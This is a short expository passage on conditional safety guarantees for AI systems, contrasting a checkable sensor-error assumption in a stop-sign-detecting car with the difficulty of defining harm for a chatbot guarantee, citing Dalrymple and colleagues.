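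A conditional guarantee is most useful when its assumptions are easier to check than the safety claim itself. People can easily check some assumptions that a system can't verify from its own readings. The stop-sign car can't detect a constant 5-metre error, for example, but a technician can find it by parking the car at a known distance from a sign. But a guarantee that a chatbot will never give harmful advice would need a robust definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such a definition would require a very detailed model of the world, which would probably be harder to check than the advice itself.
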